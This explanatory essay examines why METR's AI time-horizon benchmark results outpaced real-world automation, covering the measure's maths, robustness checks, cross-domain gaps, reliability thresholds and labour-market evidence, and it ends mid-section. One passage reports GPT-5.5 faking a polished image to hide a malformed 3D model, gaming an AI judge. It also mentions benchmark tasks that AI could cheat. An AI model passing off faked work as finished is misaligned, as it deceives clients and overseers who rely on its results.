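# Anson Ho's "Where's my ten minute AGI?": why AI benchmark results ran ahead of automation

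## The question the essay asks and the measure behind it

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* is an essay about the gap between what AI systems achieve in tests and what they do in people's work. Anson Ho published it on 2 May 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress and its effects on society. Epoch AI lists Ho as a senior researcher. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do whatever a person can do by thinking.

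Ho started from a result that METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, had released six weeks before. The best system METR had measured succeeded roughly half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing their own every day. If AI could really do an hour's work, Ho asked, why was there so little task automation, meaning AI doing a piece of work well enough that people use the result without redoing it?

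How puzzling this is depends on what "an hour" means, and METR's hour is an odd sort of quantity.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted one scale for models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when they first released the paper in March 2025. An ordinary benchmark can't do this, because the older model scores zero on questions hard enough to challenge the newer one. So they rated each task by how long it takes a person.

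The measure uses 170 tasks from three suites. Sixty-six are single steps that take one to thirty seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from a suite called HCAST, are software tasks that take from a minute to thirty hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one task of about an hour, the programmer writes a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. A computer can score all the tasks.

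Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues had no human times for 21 tasks, so they used researchers' estimates.

Then each AI system tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted a curve:

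$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a human and $p$ is the predicted chance that the system succeeds. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero, so $h$ is the task length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, which is called the system's time horizon. The other fitted number, $\beta$, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Using logarithms assumes that going from one minute to two makes a task harder by the same amount as going from four hours to eight.

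METR reads a time horizon off a curve rather than observing it directly, and the system will have failed at some much shorter tasks and solved some much longer ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR keeps up to date, gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Whether it succeeds "half the time" therefore depends as much on which tasks it is given as on chance.

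The same page clears up other possible misreadings. A horizon isn't the time an AI spends working, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would also count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By that rule, a full inbox is many short tasks, and AI should have been well able to handle it in 2025. But METR also compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who start a project without an established employee's knowledge, which suggests that AI might go wrong on emails that require such knowledge.

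### The trend is firmer than the level

Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons against release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, which they added in a later revision of the paper, reached 110 minutes. They wrote that if the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

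They also said that they trusted the slope more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so an easy or hard batch shifts all the estimates together and leaves the slope roughly unchanged. Ho agreed and emphasized the doubling time. This is slightly awkward for his own puzzle, which depends on the level of the horizon because it compares an hour with the few minutes an email takes.

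Later checks support this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis and treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A one-hour horizon could then be as long as about two and a quarter hours or as short as 26 minutes, which is still longer than a ten-minute email takes.

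A second check, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), matters more for the puzzle. It drops the assumption built into the logarithms and uses data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for an AI grows with human time. Difficulty hardly grows between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Ho's ten minutes fall within that flat stretch, so task length was probably not what kept AI out of ten-minute office work.

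### Where the measure stands now

Measured horizons have since grown much longer. In January 2026, when the longest METR had measured was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Five weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around twelve hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, conceded that the forecast already looked much too cautious. The 95% interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that long and the human times for many of those were guesses. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

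METR has since built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and the doubling time on the earlier chart is four months, down from the seven that Kwa and colleagues first found. At seven months, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about three hours by February 2026, when METR estimated twelve for Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of the interval around that estimate is above three hours, so a short horizon can no longer explain the missing automation. The update also included open-ended work. METR asked models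 to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

### The ten-minute prediction

The idea of rating AI by human working time is older than METR's paper. Kwa and colleagues credit it to Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed rating systems against experts working under a time limit instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at things like looking up facts or answering questions about a short text. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at most white-collar tasks, including diagnosing patients and giving legal opinions, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or writing a new operating system. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second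 AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

One of Ngo's predictions, which he thought more than 50% likely, was that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. Ho's title has the same form as Ngo's term, although the essay doesn't cite Ngo.

The prediction failed. Because it said "any human" and "any task", which is a stricter standard than the scale itself sets, one clear counterexample is enough to refute it, and Ho gave one about five weeks after the deadline. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. The whole job takes him about two hours, but the first step is a copy and paste. Claude, working through a browser extension,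 couldn't select the whole text, so it resorted to copying it block by block. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

Ngo's scale and METR's measure look alike, and confusing them causes a good part of the puzzle. On Ngo's scale, a one-hour AGI beats most experts at most kinds of thinking, while a system with a one-hour time horizon on METR's measure succeeds about half the time at self-contained software tasks. Ho had seen people on Twitter read METR's result as if it used Ngo's scale, and he warned against concluding that "AIs can do most tasks that humans can do in 1 hour". He doubted that anyone at METR believed this.

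Human time is also a difficult measure on both scales because a task done quickly may depend on long experience. A commenter on Ngo's post gave the example of the physicist Ed Witten, who can answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he spent years on the subject beforehand. It is unclear whether those count as one-second tasks. Ngo replied that questions like this are cherry-picked. That seems fair for string theory but less convincing for office work, where such cases are normal. For example, a two-line reply to a colleague may draw on months in the same job.

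### Three explanations, and one that Ho sets aside

Ho had written before about why benchmark scores and economic effects diverged in the past. His explanation then was mainly that researchers had underestimated how fast AI would improve. People who worked on language models in 2016 did not think of them as candidates for paid work, so they built simple stand-ins for real tasks that were cheap to make and soon became too easy for the models. That explanation doesn't fit METR's tasks very well, because METR's researchers timed professionals on them and the longest would count as valuable projects in a software company. Other reasons are needed to explain why a gap between scores and economic effects persists even with these tasks.

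Ho offers three explanations. Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of work, so a figure for software is weak evidence about other work. They also shrink quickly if the AI has to succeed much more often than half the time. And real tasks are bundled, meaning they depend on other tasks and on context, which is everything a worker knows from outside the task. He thinks the first explanation is probably the most important, but that each is strong enough to explain why people still did many ten-minute tasks.

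All three concern what AI systems can do. The obvious rival explanation is that the systems were good enough but people weren't using them. Ho addresses this in a footnote, which is the thinnest part of the essay. He grants that people are bad at judging AI. In an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, participants had to predict which tasks GPT-4 could do, and the median participant seems to have scored worse than someone who answered "50%" every time. But Ho also cites a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues, in which 27% of respondents said they never intentionally used AI at work. Of those non-users, 58% said this was because AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work. Only 14% said they didn't understand how to use the tools, and 12% said they didn't trust them.

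Ho calls the survey evidence weak, and it may be weaker than he allows. The 58% combines three reasons, and only "not helpful" is about the AI. "Not required" and "not used" describe workplace habits, as someone who blames underuse would expect. People who have never used a tool are also poor judges of whether it would help them, and Carlini's result gives some reason to doubt their judgment in particular. But poor calibration can mean expecting too much of AI as easily as too little. Neither source establishes whether underuse was a major reason that automation lagged behind benchmark results in 2025.

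A better version of the rival explanation looks at organisations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of transformation will be limited less by capabilities than by how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and a more capable model won't shorten them unless someone also redesigns the testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the broader position in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, which likened AI to electricity and the internet.

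This account overlaps with Ho's more than it first appears to. Ho also says that automating tasks has historically required reorganising a lot of work. If an AI can't answer an email because nobody recorded the meeting it refers to, Ho counts that as context the AI lacks, but one could equally say that the company hasn't changed how it keeps records. The two accounts differ on what would happen in a workplace that had already adapted.

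The AI companies come closest to being such workplaces, since their staff have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on internal work at OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure for the same model (roughly twelve minutes) and 41 times longer than Google's (roughly nine minutes). The comparison relies on a separate index of AI capability, and critics have objected that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even so, slow adoption by staff is a hard way to explain a gap that large inside OpenAI. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert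 reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Slow organisations probably explain much of the delay across the economy, but Ho's reasons based on AI capability are still needed.

### Whether there is still a puzzle

All of this assumes that AI has automated little. Ho still thought so in February 2026, when he wrote that the economic impacts "remain muted" even though models had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks. By November, the impact no longer seemed muted at Anthropic, at least. Newsroom America reported that METR had assessed the company and found that AI might be speeding up AI progress there by a factor of two.

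The closest thing to an economy-wide test is the employment of young people, whose junior tasks AI should be able to take over first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest payroll software company in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for shocks to individual firms. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helps people do it, as one would expect if task automation were the cause.

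They revised the study in August 2026 with data up to June. On their simpler descriptive measure, the gap had widened from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%, mostly because firms hired fewer people, not because of layoffs, according to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. They also gave reasons for caution. The gap shrinks once they control for education, some of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the payroll data than in some national surveys. They found no broad displacement across the workforce as a whole.

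In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a different data source, the US government's monthly household survey, to test whether AI was shutting recent graduates out of work. If it were, unemployment among them should have jumped in the summer of 2026, but it didn't. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without a degree, even when Fairlie and Wu added people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed.

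The two findings can both be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Neither study has data on tasks, though. A company may cut junior hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work next year, and an office worker may hand half of their email to a chatbot and stay on the payroll. The data do rule out anything close to the change that a naive reading of METR's chart would suggest, with AI doing most of what people can do in an hour, let alone in a working day. On that reading, Ho's question is harder to answer now than when he asked it, because the time horizon had grown from about an hour to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, while the effect on jobs is still so small that economists disagree about whether it exists.

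## How far results on software tasks carry over to other work

Nearly all the tasks behind METR's time horizon involve software. Ho's leading explanation for why benchmark results ran ahead of automation is that a system with a long horizon in one kind of work can have a very short one in another. By some measures, people can do only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy remotely, and software makes up an even smaller share.

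Ho's most extreme example is chess. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar analysis to chess programs and got horizons of hours or days for the machines of the early 1990s and decades for today's programs. Those early machines couldn't do a day's office work. The calculation relies on a link between chess ratings and human thinking time that Ho calls speculative, and there is no data on how well people play when they have decades to think. Chess programs are also an imperfect comparison for language models, because they can only play chess, while a model that does well on METR's tasks can also draft a letter or explain a contract. So chess shows that a horizon can be very misleading about other domains, but it doesn't show how misleading METR's number is for a general-purpose model.

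OSWorld is a better guide to that. In this benchmark, an AI uses an ordinary computer's screen, mouse and keyboard to do small jobs in programs such as a browser or a spreadsheet. People completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. When Ho wrote, the best AI system scored 42.5%, so systems with a one-hour horizon on software were failing more than half of these roughly two-minute tasks.

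By contrast, AI systems do well at finding information in long texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on MRCR, a test of finding particular items in very long conversations, which most people would need days to read. AI systems have since nearly solved the harder versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3% on texts of between half a million and a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

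Ho concludes that horizons can differ by many orders of magnitude between tasks, so he is not surprised that much short work remained unautomated. This explains quite well why work that involves clicking through programs was not automated. It is less convincing for email, Ho's opening example. He says himself that writing short texts is one of the things language models do best, so one of the other two explanations has to account for email.

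### Nine benchmarks on one scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tested the claim about domains using nine existing benchmarks. These had public scores for many AI systems and some evidence of how long the tasks take people. METR ran no new experiments and fitted the same kind of curve as in the original paper.

The difficulty was that many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and one number can't determine both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In those cases METR assumed the average steepness from its own software tasks and looked for the horizon $h$ that would produce the published score $s$:

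$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[c_i+(1-c_i)\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $t_i$ is the time a human takes on task $i$, and $c_i$ is the chance of guessing the right answer, which is zero unless the question is multiple choice or similar. The assumed steepness $\beta$ is 0.6, so the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time the task length doubles.

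OSWorld is a rough example if we assume all its tasks are equally long. METR divides the human time by the human success rate, because a task that people often fail is harder than its length suggests. This raises OSWorld's human time from 112 seconds to about 155. A system that scores 42.5% would have a horizon below that, at about 110 seconds. Software horizons at the time were around 100 minutes, about 55 times longer.

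METR's full analysis found a similar gap. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competitive programming, maths contests and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. The measure didn't work well for video, because models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

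It is not clear why computer use was so far behind. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, had posted a preliminary graph in *Cross-domain time horizon* and guessed that models were good at absorbing information but bad at acting coherently. A commenter thought poor vision and mouse control were more likely explanations. OSWorld's creators had found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, which supports the commenter's view. But horizons were also short on WebArena, a benchmark that gives the model a web page's underlying structure, so inaccurate clicking is probably only part of the problem.

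These estimates are much rougher than METR's software figures. For one maths benchmark, Kwa timed himself on 28 problems. For competitive programming, he used times he remembered from preparing for job interviews. The self-driving figures come from Tesla drivers' reports because Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla, doesn't publish the necessary data. METR also points out that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. The study is good evidence that software isn't an exception among tidy intellectual tasks, but it provides little evidence about most jobs.

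### A lag is different from slow growth

A domain can be behind software because its horizon is shorter today or because its horizon is growing more slowly, and these have very different consequences.

Suppose a domain's horizon is $r$ times shorter than software's and both double every $d$ months. The domain then reaches software's present level after

$$\text{lag}=d\,\log_2 r$$

months. If its horizon is 100 times shorter, it is 6.6 doublings behind. That is about 46 months at the original doubling time of seven months, and 24 months at the 3.6 months that METR reported for software in November 2026. So a hundredfold gap, which sounds enormous, is worth two to four years. METR's own estimate for computer use was about two years.

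The lag between two domains stays fixed only if their horizons grow equally fast. A domain with a two-minute horizon needs 12.3 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes less than four years if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but about 20 years if it doubles about every 20 months, as it has for Tesla's self-driving software. An error in the growth rate therefore affects a long forecast much more than an error in today's horizon.

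Commenting on a copy of Ho's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kwa broadly agreed with Ho about domains but disagreed with another commenter about how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks whose scores track economic output more closely. The other commenter expected slower improvement. Kwa predicted that such benchmarks would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates", and asked for examples to check. The commenter had none in mind, but suggested looking at what the company Mechanize was planning to build.

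METR's study included very few domains with short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. Benchmark tasks are also nearly always inexpensive to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on them, and METR expects real work in the same domain to be harder. It left open whether performance on real work lags by a constant factor or improves at a different rate. People may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is elsewhere.

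The same question matters for *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 that relies partly on extending the time-horizon trend. It uses the trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, only much faster and more cheaply. Ho's objection about domains has limited force against this prediction, because the prediction is about software. It has more force against using the same trend to date the automation of office work in general. Even AI research needs more than coding, and METR notes that the date of its automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires. Ho thinks the limits of benchmarks are one reason some researchers expect slower progress than *AI 2027* does. Another is disagreement over how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research.

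### Computer use catches up, on short tasks

In a footnote that bears on growth rates, Ho expected OSWorld to be "close to saturated (>85%)" by the end of 2025.

OSWorld scores did not reach 85% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's creators had meanwhile fixed faulty tasks and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025, according to the project's site, *OSWorld*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a dated copy of the official results, shows a best score of 72.6% for that date. The company Simular achieved it on 11 December with a system that combined two models and picked the best of ten attempts. Steel.dev, which also collects companies' own figures, lists 76.26% for a system called OSAgent in October. R&D World (2026) reported 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June, from Anthropic's own tests, but the first official results above 85% came in late July and early August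 2026, about seven months late.

So progress was slower than Ho expected in the domain he had picked to illustrate AI's weakness, but it was still fast. By METR's method for overall scores, going from 42.5% to 72.6% is about two doublings in seven months, similar to the pace in software at the time. The comparison is loose because of the revised tasks and the ten attempts. The result fits Kwa's view better than the other commenter's, at least for tasks of a couple of minutes.

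The best OSWorld score in December 2025 was also about the same as the human score on the original version. Two months later, the agents in Ho's own test still couldn't properly move an article from one website to another, so matching people on OSWorld didn't mean that AI could take over the office work the benchmark imitates.

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, comes closer to such work. It has 108 tasks in programs and websites such as Slack, a visa application portal and an insurance claims system. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times longer than in the first version, Clark reports in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter on AI research. The best system at release, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 tops the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* with 44.3%.

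A system that completes 44% of tasks of this length has a horizon of very roughly an hour, compared with about two minutes in spring 2025. METR's estimate for software had already reached twelve hours by February 2026, so the horizon for computer use was still about ten times shorter. Success fell far below the average on the longest workflows, where Snorkel AI found that leading agents completed almost nothing from start to finish.

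AI companies often quote a partial score, which is more flattering. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score is the share that the system passes. Opus 5 gets 77.7%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without internet access, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but they are weak evidence that a system can automate a task, because someone who receives a visa application with 24 of 27 items right still has to find the other three.

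### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses work that somebody paid for, whereas OSWorld's tasks come from benchmark designers, so it is the closest to the kind of benchmark the two commenters were arguing about. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, built it to find out whether gains on research benchmarks turn into economic value. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, from architecture and animation to data analysis, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

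An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges compare its work with what the paid freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, judged by what a paying client would accept.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Early reports gave 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the 20.8% it lists for GPT-6 Astra.

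Some of the early rise came from a better setup. For the July results, the researchers gave the agents tools for operating professional software and added a second agent to criticize the first one's work. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Even so, the rise from six projects to about 99 in little more than a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI improves slowly on economically valuable work. But on most projects, a client would still be better off with the freelancer. Unlike much office work, these are also projects that one person could do alone from a written brief. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on their own organisation's tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the leading models averaged 65%.

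The index also raises a problem for the idea of a time horizon outside software. The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that models' success rate did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Ho argued that different domains have different horizons, but across a real mix of remote work there seems to be no meaningful horizon. If so, the formula for the lag can't be applied, and Kwa's "constant factor" has to mean something else, such as a delay in reaching a given automation rate.

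### Why software went first

One likely reason for the gaps between domains is that some work is easier for a machine to check. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, while people put it at 6.3%. Judging a 3D model properly means opening it in the right program and inspecting it, and agents are bad at that. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model behind it was malformed. Training a model against such a judge would reward fakes like this one.

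Code is easier to check, because a computer can run it and test the result. Software is also where task automation has gone furthest. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by the news outlet Infobae, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. The figure measures who wrote the code, so it doesn't mean Claude does 90% of an engineer's job. A company that builds coding models is also about the most favorable place for them. But writing code at Anthropic is now largely automated, about a year and a half after Ho asked where the automation was.

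## How the required success rate shrinks the task length

A system with a one-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Few people would hand their inbox to an assistant like that, so Ho's second explanation can account for email, unlike differences between domains. If people only hand over work that an AI gets right nearly every time, the relevant horizon is the one at a high success rate, which is much shorter.

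### From an hour to 36 seconds

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Across all the models they tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho extended this to 99% by using odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1, so a fourfold rise in the odds went with a fourfold cut in the horizon. If that pattern continues, the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so the horizon falls to 60/99 of a minute, or about 36 seconds.

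Ho's rule is a special case of the logistic curve that METR fits to its data. Written in terms of odds, the curve is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is again the chance of success, $t$ the human time and $h$ the 50% horizon. Ho's rule sets $\beta$ to 1. The average slope that METR found on its software tasks works out at about 0.87 on this scale. With a flatter slope, a task has to be shorter still to reach the same reliability, and the 99% horizon drops to 18 seconds. A change in $\beta$ that would be hard to see on a graph has halved the answer.

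### Does an AI fail at a steady rate?

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. Five days after Ho's essay came out, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that a long task may be a chain of small steps, where failing at any one ruins the whole. The AI would then run the same risk in every minute of the task, measured in human working time, and its success rate would decay like a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

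Ord's curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, using one estimated parameter per model instead of two. It puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Gus Hamilton (2026) then tested the assumption of a steady risk by fitting a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

$$p=2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

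The failure rate is constant when $k$ is 1, as in Ord's original model, and falls as the task goes on when $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6, while Hamilton puts the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9.

For an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour, the curves give these horizons at higher thresholds:

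| Curve | Parameter | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Ho's rule | $\beta=1$ | 15 min | 3 min 9 s | 36 s |
| Logistic, METR's average slope | $\beta=0.87$ | 12 min | 2 min | 18 s |
| Constant failure rate (Ord) | $k=1$ | 19 min | 4 min 26 s | 52 s |
| Declining failure rate (Hamilton) | $k=0.6$ | 9 min | 47 s | 3 s |

Every row describes an AI that fails half of all one-hour tasks. A declining failure rate gives the shortest horizons because more of those failures come early in the hour, so the AI fails short tasks more often. It would fail about one in 87 one-minute tasks at a constant rate, and about one in 17 with $k$ at 0.6. On tasks longer than an hour, the declining rate gives better results than the constant one.

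A value of $k$ below 1 could mean that an AI becomes less error-prone as it works, or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Ord pointed out in his first essay that such a mixture produces the same pattern even if the risk of failure stays constant within each task. METR's results for GPT-5 are some evidence for the mixture, since the model either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks near its horizon. If the failures come on recognisable kinds of task, users can plan around them.

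The three-second figure is especially doubtful. Hamilton's value of $k$ for the people METR timed is 0.37, and their horizon by METR's method was about an hour and a half. With those numbers, the same formula gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, although they got nearly all of the four-second tasks right.

The curves differ much less for ten-minute tasks, which are closer to the middle of the data. With a one-hour horizon, they give a success rate of 79% to 89% on ten-minute tasks, so the best model of March 2025 would have failed between one in nine and one in five software tasks of that length. This result is more useful for Ho's title question than the 36 seconds.

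Kinniment and colleagues reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. Under Ho's rule, that corresponds to about 16 minutes at 99% on tasks of that kind. This figure only illustrates the rule, because nobody has tested a model on enough suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon. If $k$ is 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a minute and a half. Whether AI can now do ten-minute software tasks 99% of the time therefore depends on which curve is right.

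### Why the data can't settle it

Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 language models, and each curve fit seven of them better. The curves are nearly identical between 20% and 80% success and diverge at the extremes. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible explanation, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. The number is so large because an AI that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so even a perfect score would only just establish that an AI fails less than 1% of the time. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long.

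The tasks must also be almost free of faults. If 2% are broken, no model can score above 98%, and the fitted 99% horizon of every model would be zero. Existing benchmarks are far from this standard. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, have flaws, which it considers relatively low.

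Even the 80% horizon is less certain than it looks. Kwa points out that METR fits only two numbers per model, so the top of the curve can't move independently of the bottom. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon without getting worse at easy ones. None of the formulas can capture the flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, either. If that stretch is real, cutting a half-hour task down to two minutes improves reliability much less than these smooth curves suggest.

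The evidence for the trend over time is stronger, at least up to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, and METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to grow at a similar rate. If so, those horizons would trail the 50% horizon by a fixed number of doublings. Ord calculated that, with a seven-month doubling time and a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the delay is just under two years.

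OpenAI's records of its own research work suggest a longer delay. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. If those agents are similar to the model for which Naam cited an 80% horizon of twelve minutes, raising the required success rate from roughly 50% to 80% shortens the horizon at least tenfold on OpenAI's work, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks. Naam also found that this 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is a short period, but the slow growth is a reason to doubt that the curve for tidy software tasks applies to everyday work.

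### People fail too

One objection is that Ho holds AI to a standard that people don't meet. The professionals METR timed got nearly all of the four-second tasks right but only about half of the one-hour tasks. If people also have a horizon of about an hour and a half, a one-hour horizon for AI seems less disappointing.

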